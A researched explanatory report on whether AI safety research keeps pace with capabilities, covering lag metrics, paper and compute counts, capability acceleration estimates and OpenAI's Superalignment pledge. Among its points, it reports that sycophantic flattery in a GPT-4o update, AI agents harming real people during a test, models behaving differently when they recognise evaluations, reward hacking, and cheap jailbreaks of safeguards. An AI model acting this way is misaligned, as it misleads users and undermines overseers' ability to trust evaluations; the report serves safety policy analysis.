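# Keeping AI safety research from falling behind capability progress

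## What it means for safety research to lag

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because a system acts against its developers' intentions or because somebody misuses it. Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or work faster or more cheaply. Safety research lags when AI systems gain capabilities faster than people learn to make them safe. Both governments and researchers now treat this as a problem. For example, the stated purpose of the meeting behind Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was to drive investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with capabilities.

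Much of both capability research and safety research happens inside frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an engineer who tries a new mix of training data to see whether the next model writes better software is doing capability research. A colleague who studies why a model will explain something dangerous when a user rewords the question is doing safety research. Safety practice, unlike either kind of research, is the tests, safeguards and decisions that an organisation applies to its own models. For example, staff run a new model through safety tests before launch and hold it back if it fails.

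### Lag in effort, in knowledge and in practice

People who say that safety research is behind can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

Lag in effort means too few people, papers or dollars go into safety research compared with capability research. Part of the reason is economic. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, so a company that spends money to prevent them does not collect the full benefit. Effort also includes compute, the computing power that companies use to train, run and study models. A frontier company's customers, capability researchers and safety researchers all want the same chips. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of this competition, Gan (2026) assumes for a scenario that a company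 running at full speed gives half of its compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Those shares are not measurements, and counts of published papers, which are easier to get, leave out whatever companies do not publish. Effort is also only an input, and a small field may be adequate if its problems are easy.

A lag in knowledge means that no known method is good enough for current models, however much anyone spends applying it. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended, or explain why a system produced a particular output. Safeguards that hold in English sometimes fail when the user writes in a language that was rare in the training data. Researchers have also bypassed safeguards by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to show that a system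 meets a numerical standard of reliability, which computer scientists cannot yet do for an AI model.

Safety knowledge can lag even while it improves. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an alignment researcher's post on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes that come with their abilities. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend.) Dishonesty, reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing the task) and vulnerability to deliberate attack remain unsolved. The graphs are "fake" because they depict the researcher's intuitions rather than data, so the post is informed opinion.

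Lag in practice means that an organisation does not apply a usable method that already exists. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents one case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that work part of its launch checks, none of which measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched the update because the standard tests looked good and a small trial group of users liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. A rule requiring launch decisions to take existing research into account might have prevented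 the episode, while more researchers would not necessarily have done so.

Practice varies between companies as well. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes attacks on four frontier models, which broke the safeguards on two of them for under $300 each. It proposes a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that other developers already use. Public bodies can fall short too. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had acted against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. The institute paused its riskiest tests and then made two changes that required no scientific discovery. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened the agents' internet access and began to monitor tests as they run.

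### The shortfall

A simple relation helps in comparing the ways of dealing with lag. Let W be the amount of safety work that remains before people can handle some dangerous capability safely. Let r be the amount of that work researchers complete in a year, and T the number of years until the capability arrives. At a steady rate the work takes W/r years, so

shortfall = W/r − T.

A positive result means that the capability arrives first, by that many years. A negative result is slack.

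Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,200 researcher-years of work remain, researchers complete 300 a year, and the capability is two years away. The work would take four years, leaving a shortfall of two years. The table compares some changes to this starting point.

| Invented case | W (researcher-years) | r (per year) | T (years) | Shortfall (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,200 | 300 | 2 | 2 |
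| A third more safety work per year | 1,200 | 400 | 2 | 1 |
| Twice as much safety work per year | 1,200 | 600 | 2 | 0 |
| Six weeks' delay to the capability | 1,200 | 300 | about 2.1 | about 1.9 |

Doubling r removes the shortfall. A six-week delay barely reduces it, because six weeks at the old rate yields only about 35 researcher-years of work, but a two-year delay would work as well as doubling r. Increasing r also has diminishing returns: going from 300 to 400 saves a year, while going from 500 to 600 saves less than five months.

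Gan makes the same comparison more carefully, measuring safety work by the protection it provides. The hazard is the chance that humans irreversibly lose control over AI in a given month, if they have not already. In Gan's scenario, a regulator caps the hazard at close to 1 percent a month. Without any new safety knowledge, the most capable model would pose a hazard about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With every chip devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months, and all the required halvings take at least 17.2 months. Development can last at most 30 months, because it takes 18 months at full speed and the company can finish up to 12 months late before a rival catches up.

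The apparent 13 months of slack depend on how productive safety research is. If each month of research produced half as much protection as Gan assumes, the work would take more than 34 months, leaving a shortfall of about four months. At 57 percent of the assumed productivity, the slack would be zero and safety research would take all of a company's compute, so productivity would have to be higher to leave any for development. Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan fitted the figure to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

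### Why the relation is only a guide

The largest difficulty is that W is unknown, and informed people disagree about it by years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for the companies' plans to have AI speed up the safety work. Some of this disagreement is about the goal, since greatly reducing a risk takes less work than making it very small. The rest is about how hard alignment is, and neither writer bases his figure on a measurement.

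W also grows. Alignment research has traditionally studied one model in one conversation, as the Windows on Theory post notes, and now has to cover systems of vast numbers of agents. Singapore AISI revised its research priorities after a single year, partly because agents had become more capable and more widespread. Some finished work also becomes less useful. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes older safety tests less trustworthy. In the invented example, if new models add 100 researcher-years of work every year, the remaining work shrinks by only 200 researcher-years a year. The job then takes six years instead of four, and the shortfall doubles. If new models added 300 a year, researchers would never finish.

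The three quantities are also not independent, because some safety research needs capable models to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares aligning them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If that is right, r rises as T runs down, and a year of delay is more valuable late than early. The argument favors Amodei's company, which has spent those years building frontier models, though that does not make it wrong. Later research may be more productive, but it does nothing about the danger from models already in use, a drawback of waiting that Gan's model includes.

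AI systems that help with research speed up both safety and capability work, but according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure. If so, the shortfall in years can shrink even though less of the safety work is finished when the capability arrives. Suppose that AI doubles the rate of safety work in the example and triples the speed of capability work. The capability now arrives in eight months and the safety work takes two years, so the shortfall drops from 24 months to 16. But researchers have completed only a third of the safety work when the capability arrives, instead of half. When both speeds change, the work remaining at time T, which is W − rT, is a better measure than the shortfall in years.

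Some safety research also raises capability. The standard example is training from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, developers turn those judgments into a reward signal, and training then makes highly rated answers more likely. Researchers developed the technique largely to get AI systems to do what people want, which is an alignment problem. But it also helped turn models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions, which people pay to use. OpenAI says it combines rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers with rewards for answers that users like, and adjusts the weight of each. In the wrong proportions, human feedback can make a model less safe. In the sycophantic update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been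 holding sycophancy in check.

A project reduces the shortfall only if it speeds up safety work more than it speeds up the dangerous capability. Suppose a project completes 150 researcher-years of the hypothetical safety work, which saves half a year. If it also makes models so much more useful that the dangerous capability arrives half a year sooner, the shortfall doesn't change. The label "safety" on a grant or paper therefore doesn't show whether the work reduces the shortfall.

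### Ways to act

The relation leaves few options, since nobody can simply choose a smaller W. One is to raise r by speeding up safety work, whether by reserving compute for it, funding it publicly or handing parts of it to AI systems. This option is probably appealing partly because it doesn't require anyone to give up capability progress. It helps least where safety practice is what lags.

Another option is to slow capability work, which raises T. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable but argued for slowing down enough to get through the present period safely. A company that slows alone risks losing customers to less cautious rivals, a pressure that 1,386 employees of frontier companies acknowledged in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Postponing one activity for six weeks also adds less than six weeks to T if other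 research continues. Lifland reports a modelled estimate that a six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. In the invented example, adding three days to T would leave the shortfall at 1.99 years.

The remaining option is to make capability work conditional on safety work. Several developers have adopted what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, which require a company to have specified protections in place before it goes further with a model that reaches a specified level of dangerous ability. Such a rule holds capability back only when safety work fails to keep up. In principle this prevents any shortfall, but somebody has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the protections are sufficient. Bengio and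 colleagues find that current tests do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release. Lifland therefore prefers direct limits on the compute that companies use for AI research. Lifland would still give governments the power to block dangerous models, but expects every use of it to involve contested judgment calls, given the current state of risk assessment.

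## How much AI research is safety research

Lag in effort is the easiest kind to measure, because anyone can count published papers. A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 onward. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Safety here means work on misalignment and on the dangers of frontier models, so a paper about racial bias in a hiring tool would normally not count.

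The model classed 2,328 papers as safety, or 4.2 percent of the total. Nine in ten of them date from 2024 or later.

| Year | Safety papers | All other papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
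| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

The last row was counted before NeurIPS 2026, so the 999 papers understate the year's output. The 8.3 percent is probably still comparable with earlier shares, because safety takes up a similar part of all three conferences.

The share of papers about safety has grown about 25-fold, but from almost nothing. Between 2019 and 2025, the yearly number of safety papers rose by 735, while the number of other papers rose by about 8,800. In 2025 the conferences still accepted more than 15 other papers for every safety paper. Some of the other papers are about fairness or explainability, so the ratio of capability to safety research is somewhat lower.

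Growth has also been uneven across topics. Nearly half of the safety papers concern either interpretability (657 papers), which is the study of what happens inside a model, or alignment training (457). Only 34 deal with scheming and deception, and nine with control, which means limiting the harm from a model that may be working against its developers. These numbers are small partly because much safety work appears in workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts, which the count excludes.

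The researchers who did the count also searched the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of dedicated safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found such a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 (56 percent) and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve (16 percent). Nine papers are too few to serve as a baseline, but the totals for all years imply that about a third of the safety papers before 2026 had a link, so the share still fell. The search misses roughly a tenth of affiliations, which is not enough to explain the drop.

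Most of the growth in safety papers therefore comes from researchers outside the dedicated organisations. Safety may have become an ordinary subject in machine learning, or more authors may now describe ordinary machine learning as safety. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts would have trouble telling the difference. The count also gives equal weight to a minor paper and a breakthrough, and doesn't measure how much any paper reduces a serious risk.

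### What the companies publish

Conference papers are a poor guide to the balance between safety and other research inside a frontier company. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) tried to measure that balance from three companies' websites. The sample was 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. A language model used only the titles to estimate the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded to one, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

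The curve rises for OpenAI, rises slightly for Google DeepMind and falls for Anthropic. Finke found the fall surprising, since Anthropic has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three, and concluded that the reputation mostly dates from around 2023. But the data do not support a ranking, because 59 posts over ten years is about six a year, and the 90 percent confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do.

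They are also biased in different directions. Readers of a forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program did not search, so Anthropic's share looks too low. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research in the natural sciences, which lowers its safety share regardless of its work on language models. Finke suggested that Anthropic's share may also have declined because its product teams have started to publish more.

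A more serious problem is that all three companies rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better frontier model, but often publish safety work. Suppose a company runs 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects, and publishes 12 of the capability projects and 8 of the safety projects. Safety would make up 40 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its projects. If the company changed what it keeps secret, the published share would change even if nobody changed jobs. When a reader raised this problem, Finke, who has not worked at such a company, replied that at least the successful results might be expected to appear after about six months. But the forum version of the study had already warned that its measurement, though accurate, was only dubiously connected to the quantity of interest.

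### A figure for compute

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development driven by AI systems took about 12 percent.

This is lower than in Gan's scenario, where safety research gets about 9 percent of the combined compute for safety and capability research. The comparison is rough because Anthropic and Gan may define safety work differently.

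One week is also a short sample, since a single large experiment can shift the proportions. Anthropic, which published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, would expect its numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down together. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic regards compute as one of the easiest inputs to verify, but no outsider has verified this split so far. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, planned to check it during a review of Anthropic in autumn 2026, but Anthropic dropped that part of the review midway, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

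### How fast capabilities are improving

Devoting a small share of research effort to safety would matter less if capabilities were improving slowly. METR's review dealt mainly with how fast they are improving. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews with employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a clear way to check the answer.

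The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Bot Mutiny gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of it.

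Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Even the evidence the evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers an alternative explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning (trial and error, with rewards for good results) to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models did not make this jump until late 2025. On this account, Anthropic got the same one-time boost about a year later, and help from AI may have had little to do with it. That would also explain why the estimate shrinks when METR includes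 other developers, some of whom had already sped up.

The dispute matters for the shortfall because T may keep shrinking if AI is speeding up its own development. If the change was a one-time boost, T became shorter only once, and safety researchers can plan around the new pace. Public data is not yet enough to tell which is happening. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on several measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but none on an index built from unusual programming tasks. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. The speed-up may therefore be largest on the kinds of task that companies train for.

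### OpenAI's pretraining loss

METR's other estimate uses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, called a token. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n.

Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

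In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, using a fixed set of its own code as the test passage. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that OpenAI's models are gaining abilities seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had almost equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve, explains that the measure leaves out this stage because it comes after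 pretraining. Conversely, a sharp fall in loss need not produce an equally sharp rise in other scores. METR has been looking for reasons why OpenAI's loss departed from its earlier trend while two broad capability indices did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The steep line may also be too short to count as a trend. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argued that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the line after February mostly reflects OpenAI catching up, and the pace should slow once it has. gw did not claim to know that this was the explanation, but argued that METR should have ruled it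 out before suggesting others.

Together, the two estimates make it likely that capability progress sped up at two leading companies, but nobody can say by how much. Better tests may not resolve this soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR and reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

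### When a safety score measures capability

Measuring progress in safety is harder still. A natural approach is to check whether models do better on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether these scores measure anything separate from general ability.

They first gathered the results of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighting that captured the most variation between models (the first principal component). They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a given safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

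Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the ETHICS set of moral judgments, and MT-Bench, which grades the quality of conversation. Scores on tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) correlated with capability much less. More capable models did worse on safety in WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in making weapons, because they had more of that knowledge.

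Two measures of a model's confidence, calibration error and the Brier score, illustrate the problem. Suppose one model answers 60 percent of questions correctly and always reports 60 percent confidence, while a stronger model answers 90 percent correctly and always reports 90 percent. Each model's confidence matches its accuracy, so both have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The weaker model scores 0.24 and the stronger one 0.09. A developer could present the lower score as progress in honesty about uncertainty, although the stronger model simply knows more. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores followed capability closely in their data, while calibration error did not.

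"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" uses the term safetywashing for presenting capability gains as safety gains. It recommends directing safety research at properties that do not improve by default as models become more capable. A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate strongly with general capabilities. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, some of the remaining safety work is getting done without special effort. But it would be a mistake to credit safety research for that improvement, or to assume that properties which do not improve by default have improved too. Counting safety papers requires the same caution, because a paper can qualify as safety research based on a benchmark that any better model would have passed.

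Safety scores are also becoming less reliable because models are getting better at recognising tests. In an experiment described in METR's *Notes* in November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. If models behave better when they recognise an alignment test, their safety scores could rise as they become more capable, even if their ordinary behaviour stays the same.

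### What researchers think

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. About 70 percent thought society should prioritize safety research more than it did at the time, up from 49 percent in a similar 2016 survey.

The survey was conducted in late 2023, when safety made up 1.5 percent of the papers at the three conferences. Respondents who wanted more safety research then might be satisfied with 8.3 percent, or might want still more, given how much the models have changed. Only about 15 percent of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The result is good evidence that concern about the balance was common among researchers, well beyond the small group who specialise in safety, but it doesn't show what share they would consider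 enough.

### Is the gap growing?

Some of the evidence that knowledge is lagging comes from the companies themselves. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape the character of the company's model, Claude, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer has little reason to exaggerate the failures of its own methods, so this deserves more weight than a critic's complaint. In the same month, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that frontier models in general are becoming harder to oversee.

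These findings show that current methods are inadequate for current models. The sycophantic update and the weak safeguards at some companies show that practice sometimes lags behind known methods, though a few cases cannot show how often. Safety makes up a small share of conference research and, by Anthropic's own estimate, of the company's research compute. Whether these shares are too small depends on W, which is unknown.

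It is harder to say whether safety as a whole is falling further behind. Safety papers at the three conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025, and by METR's central estimate the pace of capability progress at Anthropic also roughly doubled. Suppose, generously, that twice as many papers means twice as much useful safety work. In the invented example from the previous section, r would rise from 300 to 600 researcher-years a year and T would fall from two years to one. Researchers would still complete 600 of the 1,200 researcher-years before the dangerous capability arrived. They would complete fewer if the additional papers contributed less than the earlier ones did. A widening gap is a reasonable inference, but it assumes that the additional papers are less useful, which can't be tested by counting papers.

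## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its promised share of compute

The best-known attempt to reserve compute for safety research began on 5 July 2023, when OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. The team was to find out how to get AI systems that are much smarter than humans to do what people intend. Existing alignment methods rely on people to judge a model's output, and OpenAI expected these methods to fail once people could no longer do so. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread across that period.

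Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human and run it on a vast scale, which would take far more chips than an ordinary research group needs. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that most of the existing alignment team joined, and quotes Leike as saying that 20 percent of compute "is not a small amount".

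### What the promise covered

The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so chips it acquired later did not increase the promised amount. Many readers took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and described it as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years".

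In this invented example, the chips OpenAI had secured by then supply 100 units of compute a year, and its total compute doubles every year. The table compares three possible meanings of the pledge. The percentages are shares of each year's total compute.

| Year | Total compute | A fifth of all compute | 20% of the 2023 base each year | 5% of the 2023 base each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
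| 2 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| 3 | 400 | 80 (20%) | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.3%) |
| 4 | 800 | 160 (20%) | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| All four | 1,500 | 300 (20%) | 80 (5.3%) | 20 (1.3%) |

The most generous reading of the promise gives alignment 15 times as much compute as the least generous. If the base is fixed at 2023 compute, OpenAI could keep its promise while alignment's share of total compute fell to 2.5 percent or less in the fourth year. A flat 5 percent of all compute would come to 75 units over the four years, almost as much as 20 percent of the 2023 base every year, and the yearly amount would still be growing at the end.

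The Superalignment team did not know how OpenAI would calculate the promised 20 percent of compute. A source told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that OpenAI never set clear metrics for it. The promise could have meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. Under the last schedule, nobody could have shown that OpenAI was behind until the final year, which ends in July 2027.

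OpenAI also pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, rather than to the Superalignment team itself. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so compute those teams spent on the problem could count towards the 20 percent. Work on the safety of current models was separate and presumably did not count. The boundary is hard to draw, though, because a method that helps people check a model's answers may be useful for both ChatGPT and a much smarter successor.

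A fixed base helps the company because it knows in advance how much compute it is giving up. Outsiders could not calculate that amount because the announcement did not say how much compute OpenAI had secured.

### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount through the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Vice president of research Bob McGrew delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

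These anonymous sources had reason not to give their names. Departing employees had to sign an agreement that allowed OpenAI to take back their vested equity if they criticised the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. The people best placed to tell the public about a broken promise therefore risked losing a lot of money if they did. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its exit paperwork.

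Leike supported part of their account under his own name. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". This is milder than claiming that OpenAI broke a numerical promise, and it doesn't settle what the promise meant. But a team still far below its supposed allocation should not have to struggle for compute, however the company calculated that allocation.

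Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman and then reinstated him after staff rebelled. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never came back to work. The pledge had depended on him, because no one else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the problem had existed from the start, and both accounts may be right.

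In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising systems smarter than themselves. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model, typically performing between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but worse than when it was trained on correct answers. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how developers align real products. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers that month. But according to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

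### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, ten months into the team's planned four years. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and, as Fortune (2024) reported, that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company.

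Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to rise to match the stakes of each new model. They called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. That change may have been reasonable, but it left open how much compute the team had received.

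Leike went to Anthropic, where he continued to lead alignment research, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, so the field kept at least some of the expertise that OpenAI lost. At least six other safety researchers from different teams had left OpenAI in the preceding months, by Kahn's count. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, later described a "chilling effect" on employees trying to publish research about the risks of very capable AI, as Fortune (2024) reported that August.

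### OpenAI's later safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since then. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Despite its name, the team was not a technical successor to Superalignment, so its closure is weak evidence about how much alignment research the company does.

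In July 2026, OpenAI made a change that affected technical work more directly. It put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety, while Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, prepared to leave. This was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The next month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

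An organisation chart is weak evidence of how much safety work gets done, because staff can do the same job under a new manager and a team can keep its name after losing its influence. The number of safety researchers and the amount of compute they have would be better evidence, but OpenAI did not include these figures in either of its long posts about safety and research that summer.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models uses about 20 percent as much compute as the activity being monitored. The system looks for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft, and alerts staff who can stop the activity. It covers only some of the company's work. If a company used 1,000 units of compute for research and monitored 300 of them, monitoring would use 60 units, or 6 percent of the research total. The estimate also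 differs from OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent because monitoring is safety practice, while the pledge was for research.

The original research problem remains open. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026), published ten months before the end of the four-year period, that it did not yet know how to get safely to fully automated AI research with aligned systems. It was still pursuing an automated researcher, now aiming for March 2028, and said it could not assume that alignment and safety would keep pace.

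### Whether reserving compute can work

The case for reserving a share of compute is that safety research tends to lose when it competes for chips one request at a time. A new product has waiting customers and expected revenue, which an experiment on controlling systems that don't exist yet lacks. Managers can have a sensible reason for each refusal and still leave the research short of compute over several years. A reserve commits the chips in advance, so researchers can plan projects that last longer than a quarterly budget.

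OpenAI's data from 2026 illustrates how quickly other projects absorb spare chips. In August, the company restricted Astra, an upcoming model, to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to one kind of training work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent. Because the other models already used more chips, the rise offset about 85 percent of the fall. OpenAI concluded that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". There is little reason to expect much freed compute to go to safety research unless somebody reserves it for that purpose.

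A reserve can also waste compute. Twenty-five researchers may not have enough good experiments to fill a fifth of a large company's chips, and safety research can be short of people or ideas rather than compute. In the shortfall relation, more compute raises r only if compute limits the work. Compute apparently did limit Superalignment's work, at least on the larger projects. A company could reduce the waste by lending unused chips to other teams, provided safety researchers could reclaim them at short notice.

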